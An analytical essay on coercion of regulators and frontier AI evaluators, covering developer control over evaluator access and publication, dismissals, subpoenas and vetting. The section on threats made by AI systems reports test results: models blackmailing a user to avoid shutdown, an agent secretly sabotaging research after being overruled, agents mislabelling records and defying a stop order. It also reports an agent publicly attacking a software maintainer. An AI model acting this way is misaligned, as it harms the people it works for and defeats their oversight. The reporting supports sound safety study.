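In the example, this gives 0.2 × 20, or four successes for each failure. If one in ten successful threats came to light instead of one in forty, the same twelve known cases would imply equal numbers of successes and failures. Nobody knows the chances of discovery, so nobody can tell from the known cases how often threats work.

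How each case became public gives some idea of what stays hidden.

| Target | How the public found out | Did the alleged coercer get the desired result? |
|---|---|---|
| US tax officials | The church celebrated its exemption, and reporters later investigated | Yes, though the reason is disputed |
| Kövesi | Romanian prosecutors brought charges | No known concession |
| Newbould | The press reported the sting, and court cases revealed the bonuses | No |
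| South African auditors | The Auditor-General told Parliament | Unknown |
| Powell | Powell published a statement | No |
| Cook | Trump announced her dismissal | Not by late November 2026 |

Powell's case nearly stayed secret. Grand juries work in secret, and courts normally seal any related dispute that would reveal what a jury is investigating. Boasberg could release the papers because Powell and Pirro had already confirmed the main facts in public. Had Powell responded to the subpoenas by quietly supporting a rate cut, no one would have asked the court to cancel them, the court would not have issued an opinion about their purpose, and economists would have debated whether the cut was wise.

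The Scientology settlement is the exception, a possible case of successful coercion with a public result. About 10,000 people gathered in a Los Angeles arena to cheer the organisation's exemption. Reporters could work backwards from that strange result, which they cannot do when an inspector decides not to open a file, because that decision produces no public result.

The known targets were also unusually well placed to resist. Kövesi ran a prosecution service, Makwetu could go to Parliament, and the Federal Reserve had skilled lawyers and a law protecting its governors. A junior inspector with debts and a temporary contract has none of these advantages, so an attempt to coerce her is less likely to fail and become known. The known coercers may also be unrepresentative, since careless ones are easier to catch.

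A short list of known cases could mean that threats are rare, rather than that many succeed and stay hidden. Officials can also wrongly claim to have been coerced, particularly when they face an accusation that may be true, so a list of complaints will include some people who were not coerced.

A better sample would begin with decisions instead of complaints. Researchers could pick closed inspections or softened audit findings at random, compare the early drafts with the final versions, and interview staff who have since left. Most of the changes would probably have innocent explanations, but successful threats would at least be as likely to enter the sample as failed ones.

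## Whether frontier AI evaluators face such threats

Frontier AI evaluators depend on the companies they check at least as much as auditors depend on their clients, and in the autumn of 2026 the best known of them also faced hostile publicity. Neither fact shows that anyone has coerced them, since an evaluator may be cautious around a company that holds no damaging material about her, and journalists may embarrass her without trying to change a report.

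### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluator is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do without human help. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR also investigates incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined OpenAI's records of the attack and published a report in August.

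METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them.

OpenAI chose METR and the research labs Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for its first round of inside assessments in November 2026. Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, also test models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls its agreements with both of them voluntary. Voluntary access can still produce unwelcome results. CAISI found two new security flaws in one of OpenAI's products, and OpenAI itself announced them.

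### What developers control

A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against bank statements and other firms' invoices. An AI evaluator has few such outside records, because the developer holds the unreleased models, the training data and the logs of what the models did. The developer therefore decides what the evaluator can see. It also negotiates the contract and can mark parts of the evaluator's report as confidential. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that control over access could give the companies leverage over what evaluators report.

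When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. METR (2026) said both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR had not changed its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

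### The dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. He said they should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

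Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal would have had employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make the evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

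Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

Anthropic then published fairly generous terms for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

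OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

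| Arrangement | Access | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One researcher each, accompanied on site; code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without independently disclosing OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute in public |
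| Lowest-tier evaluators at Anthropic | Narrow investigations | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six staff for four months; selected models and records, approved employees | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Six weeks; selected models, tests and safety documents | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

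The terms in the first row come from Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They were the least favourable to readers, who cannot allow for a missing passage if they don't know it is missing.

Critics thought OpenAI's agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

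Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the admission is in OpenAI's announcement. The newsletter makes a more serious objection, that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

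### Dependence without a threat

The developers in this dispute were bargaining over their own secrets. They can take away an evaluator's access, but a lost contract harms her whole organisation, which can discuss it openly and complain about it. If she is threatened with exposure, the harm would fall on her alone, and she may be desperate to keep even her colleagues from learning why she changed her mind.

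Refusing access can still become coercive. Under Nozick's test, a developer that never gives an evaluator access leaves her no worse off, so an offer of access is an inducement. Once the developer has publicly promised access, she can reasonably expect it, and withdrawing it over an unwelcome finding looks more like a punishment. In the bribe-and-threat model, the inducement and the punishment affect her decision in the same way.

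Evaluators' dependence on developers can also affect a report without any demand. METR and Redwood said in their Hugging Face report that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Reuters reports that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. This is somewhat similar to how Leaver's regulators go easy on a firm to avoid its criticism, though METR and Redwood were concerned about access for future investigations, not about their next jobs. Their admission is unusual, given how few officials in the Swedish surveys said that pressure had affected their decisions.

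A developer can get mild reports without changing anyone's behaviour, because it chooses its evaluators. Suppose five organisations could do an assessment and the developer invites the two mildest. Both report honestly, but the public gets a more reassuring picture than all five would have given.

The record so far doesn't suggest that developers have succeeded in coercing METR. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, METR and Redwood reported a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, and OpenAI chose METR again the following month. These are good reasons to doubt that METR writes whatever developers want, although published findings cannot show what an evaluator decided to leave out.

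Redaction is a more immediate problem. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR could still say that Anthropic's earlier public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

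Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He may be right, but a developer could make the same argument about almost any evidence of rapid progress, and outsiders cannot judge it without seeing what the company removed.

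Embedded work could also give a developer material for an exposure threat. Anthropic gives METR's staff company hardware and office space, and METR and Redwood used devices issued by OpenAI. Companies can usually monitor activity on such devices, so a developer may obtain an evaluator's private messages or evidence that the evaluator was careless with a confidential file. The developer could legitimately complain about the mistake, but offering to overlook it in return for a milder finding would be coercion, as with the auditor's old shareholding.

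### The dismissals at OpenAI

An accusation of mishandling confidential information is difficult to answer in public, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. Shortly before 8 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he had done wrong. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

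OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the evidence would presumably include the information OpenAI wants to protect.

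The three were employees, not evaluators, and none of these accounts describes an offer to keep them if they stopped talking to METR. Their dismissal matters to evaluators because an investigation depends on staff who are willing to speak. Wang thought her former colleagues would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. If they do, they may tell METR less, even if no one threatens METR itself.

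Apollo's terms could reinforce that caution. If an employee contacts Apollo's assessors and OpenAI has not approved that employee, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something about her manager may well decide not to.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI's critics have made more direct complaints of intimidation. In 2025 the company was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor. As part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits called the requests overly broad and said they looked like legal intimidation.

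One recipient was Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served him with two subpoenas in early August, one to Encode and the other to him personally. Calvin says a sheriff delivered the papers to his home. OpenAI asked about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI also asked for his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, an AI transparency law that Encode helped draft.

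Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, received a nearly identical subpoena. OpenAI asked him for all communications with journalists, lawmakers, former employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston said he would happily have answered if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him. He suspected that the company might want to bury his group in paperwork while officials in California and Delaware decided whether to approve OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure.

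Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was intimidating anyone. He said Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards.

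Kwon's explanation accounts well for the questions about money, since a company being sued by a rival has good reason to ask whether he secretly pays its critics. It accounts less well for the questions about SB 53, because Encode could have discussed the bill with lawmakers whether or not Musk was involved. Still, lawyers routinely ask for more than they need, and messages about the bill might have mentioned a funder. Judge Boasberg asked whether an improper purpose was the dominant one behind the Powell subpoenas. That would be the right question here too, but these accounts contain much less evidence of OpenAI's motives than he had of Trump's.

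Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the tactics did not seem great and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He also thought OpenAI had real grounds to worry about Musk.

The subpoenas demanded documents, and none of these accounts describes an offer to withdraw one if a group stopped criticising the company or supporting the bill. If OpenAI did mean to wear its critics down, that was legal harassment rather than an exposure threat, although the documents could have become leverage later, for example by revealing which former employees had been talking to campaigners.

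Evaluators might also receive subpoenas that aren't meant to frighten them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR and Redwood investigated that attack, so either side could reasonably want their notes. An evaluator would still have to pay lawyers and hand over private messages.

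The most explicit threat in the evidence here was aimed at politicians. During the 2022 US elections, a campaign group financed by the cryptocurrency industry attacked candidates it considered unfriendly. In a *New Yorker* interview quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, someone familiar with the group's strategy summed up its message to anyone even slightly critical as "we'll end your career". Chris Lehane, who organised the group, later became OpenAI's head of global affairs and helped to set up Leading the Future, a similar group for the AI industry. He says he is not involved in its daily decisions, and OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs it. In the reputation model, such a history could make later targets more fearful even if nobody repeated the threat, but no evaluator is known to have changed a finding because of it.

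### The articles about METR

Amodei had named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted, and within days several writers attacked its independence. The newsletter writer Kevin Bass traced its funding to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Bass argued that METR therefore depended on people who gain when Anthropic does well, and he called for a Congressional investigation. His post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check his claims.

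Other writers focused on personal histories. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeated points from the *New York Post*, including that a former colleague and housemate of Amodei had led the organisation METR grew out of. It also pointed to staff members' ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and whose donors fund much AI safety research. The Stanford Review compiled the past jobs, online accounts and personal relationships of people at METR and Redwood. Some of this is relevant to whether they can judge a developer fairly, but a researcher's former relationship with someone unconnected to the developer is not.

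These articles could hurt the people they named, but they don't meet the conditional-demand test, because the writers published what they had without offering to withhold it in return for a different report. Bass's call for an investigation was a demand on Congress, not on METR. Once the facts were public, the writers could also no longer threaten to reveal them.

The critics also disagreed about what was wrong with METR's work. Bass thought METR had reason to be too kind to Anthropic, whereas *The Stanford Review* thought METR's Hugging Face report had served a campaign to slow AI development. A milder report would have pleased the *Review* but confirmed Bass's suspicions. Leaver's model concerns criticism from only one side, so criticism from both should do less harm to METR's judgement.

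METR had already disclosed some of the ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its acknowledgement that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. METR's conflict-of-interest policy states that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company and that it tries to find broad and independent funders. Moskovitz said that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. That answers a charge of greed, but the foundation can still give away more money if its shares rise in value.

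Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated. The comparison is only partly fair, since accountants take fees from the company they audit and METR does not. His better argument is that METR lacks a supervisor's authority, because Anthropic can end its access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. This would still be true if METR's staff had no ties to the industry.

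Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He then asks how readers would feel if the companies sold oil or tobacco. They would probably be suspicious, which is enough to support his point about public trust. Showing that the funding changed a finding would require comparing METR's reports with those of evaluators who have different funders.

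Some commercial ties are more direct. Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A letter on embedded evaluation signed by more than 200 researchers argues that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The newsletter thezvi mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Accenture's business with Anthropic and OpenAI's reported interest in Goodfire are possible inducements, comparable to an auditor's consulting contracts.

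None of these articles, agreements or reports describes anyone privately threatening to expose an evaluator unless she changed a finding. In their letter, the researchers ask for protection from retaliation, which shows that evaluators worry about it, not that it has happened. The lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that no threats occur. Embedded evaluation is a few months old, few people do it, confidentiality agreements restrict what they can say, and an evaluator who had given in to a threat would be especially unlikely to mention it.

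### Threats made by AI systems

AI systems could also threaten the people who oversee them. In simulated tests in 2025, researchers found that models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recount these results in a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. The people and companies in the tests were invented, but the blackmail was still structured like coercion of an overseer, because the user had authority over the model and the harm depended on how he used that authority.

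Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but good results on a familiar scenario may not carry over to a new one, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The follow-up study therefore tested for other failures. In one simulation, an AI agent worked on a research project after its objections to a planned experiment were overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the project in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did, though most of them sometimes intervened openly.

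These rates are uncertain because the samples are small. By the statistical method Lynch and colleagues use, 11 cases in 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers also deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so even an exact rate would not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

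Secret interference could mislead an evaluator without threatening or pressuring her. The same study found models that mislabelled records to influence later decisions. METR and Redwood had to delegate much of their Hugging Face analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and they warned that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Another simulation shows how easily an agent can end up with damaging material. A company founder asked an AI agent to help close down his business, and his files contained signs of fraud. In some runs the agent helped him hide them. In one run it passed what it had found to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The agent disclosed the material without demanding anything, so this was not blackmail. It would have been using the files as leverage if it had offered the founder silence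 in return for more permissions.

In a real case in February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, widely used free software for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. Their summary mentions no warning beforehand, so the attack was more like a punishment for refusing than a threat he could have avoided by agreeing. Any pressure on him would have come from the prospect of further attacks.

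Like a regulator, the maintainer was deciding whether someone else's work met a standard, and the case shows how little effort retaliation can take. In the bribe-and-threat model, smaller favours become worth pursuing as threats become easier to make. If research and writing take almost no effort, even one rejected change to a chart-drawing program may be worth an attack. A human blackmailer also risks prison, which does not deter software, though it might deter the person who runs it.

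Attacks that are easy to produce may also become less effective. If agents regularly publish denunciations of people who reject their work, readers will learn to ignore them, much as voters in Dal Bó and Di Tella's model ignore smears. This would help an evaluator against invented or trivial accusations, but not against an agent that had found a genuine document in her email.

People can also use AI systems to attack someone and then deny responsibility. Obsolete reported that a sister organisation of Leading the Future paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the AI industry. Leading the Future said that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship. That may be true, but an evaluator targeted by such a campaign would struggle to show who ordered it or what they wanted from her.

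## Vetting: finding what could be used against an official or evaluator

Vetting means checking a person's history, finances and ties before and during sensitive work. An employer can use it to find damaging material about its staff before a coercer does. Vetters usually also look for disloyalty, dishonesty and carelessness.

### The American guidelines

The United States publishes its criteria for deciding who may do national security work. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) apply to people who need access to classified information or who hold a "sensitive position", meaning one whose holder could do material harm to national security. The guidelines cover contractors and consultants, but not members of Congress, judges appointed by the president, or auditors of ordinary company accounts.

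Officials called adjudicators weigh each case under thirteen guidelines. Whatever the conduct, they must consider nine factors, including "the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress". Three of the guidelines also mention coercion or duress.

| Guideline | What raises a concern | What can ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Relatives, housemates, property or conduct abroad that a foreign interest could use to apply pressure | Prompt reporting of contacts and threats; interests too small to serve as pressure |
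| Sexual behaviour | Behaviour that leaves the person open to coercion | The behaviour can no longer serve as a basis for coercion, or is private, consensual and discreet |
| Personal conduct | Conduct, or concealment of it, that leaves the person open to exploitation or duress | Positive steps to reduce or remove the vulnerability |

The guideline on personal conduct matters most for threats of exposure. It covers pressure from a foreign intelligence service "or other individual or group", which includes an American company. It also covers "activities which, if known, could affect the person's personal, professional, or community standing", a phrase broad enough to describe either a past fraud or an unpopular hobby.

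The stated concern of the guideline on finances is that someone short of money may break the law to get some. The guideline doesn't mention coercion, and it treats debt more as a vulnerability to inducements than to threats.

Adjudicators also expect candour. An applicant who refuses to answer fully will normally fail. Deliberately omitting a relevant fact is a concern in its own right, though it counts in the applicant's favour if she corrects the omission before anyone confronts her. An applicant who hides a debt on the form therefore lets a coercer threaten to reveal both the debt and the lie.

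The allowance for "strictly private, consensual, and discreet" sexual behaviour seems inconsistent with the rest, since keeping behaviour secret gives a blackmailer something to reveal. It makes sense as a limit on how far the government may pry. Adjudicators must still judge whether anyone would care about the secret, and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

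### Why disclosure weakens a threat

A threat of exposure weakens with each person who already knows the secret. Suppose an auditor expects to lose 8 if she is exposed: 5 from being dismissed by her firm, 2 from her husband's reaction and 1 from gossip. If she tells the firm and it decides to keep her, she would lose only 3 from exposure. In the earlier example, where the official would lose 10 by agreeing, the bribe needed would then rise from 2 to 7.

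Telling her husband would reduce the threat further, but it could also cause the reaction she fears. Disclosure sometimes brings about the same harm sooner, though nobody can then use the threat of it as leverage. The American guidelines do not list telling one's family as a mitigating step, but an adjudicator could presumably count it as one.

Disclosure does not remove all leverage over an auditor. A coercer may hold details that she left out, or a photograph that is much worse than her summary of it. A threat to harm relatives abroad does not depend on secrecy.

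Whether people disclose a compromising fact depends on how they expect the employer to respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an applicant counts losing the job as a loss of 10. If she thinks the employer rejects half of those who admit to such a fact, her expected loss from telling is 5. If hiding it carries a one in five chance of discovery and dismissal, her expected loss from hiding it is only 2, so she hides it. If she thinks the employer rejects only one in ten, her expected loss from telling is 1, so she tells. An employer that punishes every admission can easily end up with more secrets among its staff than one that doesn't.

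### How often coercion produces spies

Vetting people for vulnerability makes sense only if coercers exploit vulnerable people often enough to matter. Espionage is a useful test because researchers have studied the motives of spies for decades. PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department, has kept a database on American spies since 1987. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) describes it as covering 173 people and relying largely on open sources.

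The Washington Times (2008) reported the study's counts for the two largest motives. Before 1990, 77 people had spied solely or mainly for money and 22 for ideology. From 1990 on, 10 had spied for money and 17 for ideology or loyalty to another country or cause. If these counts, which total 126, cover the whole database, the other 47 people in it (27%) had another main motive.

That 27% also includes cases driven mainly by ego, thrill-seeking or the wish to please someone, so coercion was the main motive in at most just over a quarter of cases, and probably in far fewer. The newspaper gives no separate figure for coercion.

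Taylor and Snow (2010), in *Cold War Spies*, found that money was the primary motive in 55.4% of the Cold War cases they studied. Their chart of motives by decade has lines for money, ideology, ingratiation and disgruntlement, but none for coercion. They recall that William Webster, while Director of Central Intelligence, told a reporter he knew of no traitor since 1986 with any motive beyond money.

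These studies can count only the spies who became known. A spy facing prison has a reason to claim that somebody forced him, which would make coercion look more common than it was. The studies could also understate the risk of coercion, because vetting may have kept the most vulnerable people out of secret work, and anyone who reported a blackmailer instead of obeying never became a spy. Sorting spies by main motive can also hide coercion that came later, since a buyer can threaten to expose someone who sold one document for money unless he hands over more.

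A foreign intelligence service may need years of documents from a source who could betray it at any time, so it has good reason to prefer a willing one, whereas a company may need an inspector only not to open one file. Coercion could therefore be more common against regulators than in espionage. But the espionage record does not support building a vetting system mainly around blackmail, and debts and grievances deserve at least as much attention as secrets.

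### The dismissal of gay employees

For decades the US government treated gay employees as vulnerable to blackmail. In February 1950 a State Department official told senators that 91 employees, most of them gay, had left the department as security risks. A Senate subcommittee led by Clyde Hoey then investigated and concluded in December that gay people were unsuitable for government work, partly because foreign agents could blackmail them into giving up secrets.

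The subcommittee's main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who spied for Russia before the First World War. The subcommittee cited no case of an American official who had betrayed secrets because someone threatened to expose him as gay. Historians have since doubted that blackmail explains even Redl's spying, for which the Russians paid him very well.

It had better evidence for the narrower claim that criminals blackmailed gay men for money. This did happen, but the victims paid largely because they could be arrested and lose their jobs if they were exposed.

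In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 listed "sexual perversion" and susceptibility to coercion among the grounds for judging a federal employee a security risk. Thousands of people lost their jobs in the following years.

The order gave blackmailers much of the leverage it was supposed to guard against. A gay clerk whose family and friends all knew still had something to fear, because his employer would dismiss him if it found out. In the auditor example, the employer's reaction would account for most of the 8. The clerk also couldn't report a blackmailer without ending his career. An agency willing to keep him would have removed most of the threat and would probably have heard about any blackmail attempt.

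Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service dismissed in 1957, spent decades fighting the policy. He advised gay applicants for security clearances to be open about their sexuality, so that the government could no longer argue that someone might blackmail them. Applicants who followed his advice could still lose their homes or families, but it exposed the weakness of the official reasoning. If vulnerability to blackmail had been the real objection, it should have disappeared once they had nothing left to reveal. The subcommittee also objected to gay people because it considered them immoral and unstable.

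The Civil Service Commission stopped excluding gay people from most civilian federal jobs in 1975, but investigators continued to treat homosexuality as a problem for security clearances. In August 1995, President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12968 barred agencies from drawing a negative inference solely from a person's sexual orientation. The Security Executive Agent kept that rule in the current guidelines. The order couldn't remove every source of leverage because gay sex remained a crime in some states until the Supreme Court struck down those laws in 2003.

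### What AI evaluators check

Most frontier AI evaluators work for private organisations, so the American guidelines apply to them only if they need classified access or hold sensitive positions. Their field has its own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations and dates it to 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and is also one of OpenAI's assessors.

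Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of its provisions. The developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors.

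Bak-Coleman objects that the employment question covers only current jobs. An evaluator could have left the developer last month, or have a job offer from it, and still truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. He gives the example of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own disclosures for the talks, so METR did tell its readers, although the checklist hadn't required it to.

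He also argues that a developer could control the organisation that evaluates its rival, as long as the evaluator disclosed the stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. He accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a company may discuss a product that competes with that company's, but may not vote on recommendations about it.

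He also complains that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. Perhaps no checklist could solve that last problem, because nearly every evaluator has this hope and disclosing it would tell readers little.

After his first article, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1 as evidence of their rules on independence, and his second article responds to them. The AI Evaluator Forum's own September letter on embedded evaluation, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms but adds that "far more work will be necessary".

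The provisions that Bak-Coleman quotes cover ownership, money and jobs, not coercion. A developer that threatened to withdraw an evaluator's funding might breach the ban on financial control, but it would not breach that ban by hinting, before her report came out, that it knew about her affair. She could therefore fill in the quoted part of the checklist truthfully while acting under threat.

The forum's letter comes closer. In it, the forum asks for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will keep their income after unflattering findings. These measures would help against legal harassment and financial pressure, but the letter doesn't address damaging personal material.

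Security specialists have mostly considered the opposite danger, that evaluators might harm developers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk from giving outsiders access, including theft of a model, accidental exposure and stolen login details. Google supported the project, which consulted 39 experts. The list does not include coercion of an evaluator, although a coerced evaluator could cause several of the listed harms, for instance by handing over her password. A report softened under coercion would not fit any of the seven, because it harms the public without exposing the developer's secrets.

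### An evaluator with a debt and an old account

Suppose an evaluator is about to spend four months inside an AI developer. She owes $60,000 from a failed business and has told nobody at work. Ten years ago she also ran an anonymous account that mocked other researchers, some of whom now work for the developer.

Her organisation should first tell her what it will do with her answers, since she has little reason to be honest if she expects to lose the assignment. It can then ask whether she is behind on any payments, and whether the creditor has ties to the developer, its investors or its rivals. It can also ask whether she has written about the developer or its staff under another name, and whether anyone has recently mentioned the debt or the account to her. Because no list of questions will cover everything, it should also ask whether someone could use anything else to pressure her over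 this project.

One person outside her team, perhaps an external lawyer, can hold the details. Her manager needs to know only whether she can do the work and on what conditions. The developer and the organisation's donors should not be told about the debt, because either could use it against her. Readers of the report are entitled to know about the account only if the posts bear on her fairness towards the developer. It is up to her whether to tell her husband about the debt, though the lawyer could point out that telling him would leave a coercer with less to threaten her with.

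Disclosure deals with the threat to reveal the debt, but she still owes the money, and the developer could offer to pay it off. A repayment plan or an advance on her salary would make that offer less tempting. Under the American guidelines, seeking financial counselling or making a good-faith effort to repay counts in a person's favour.

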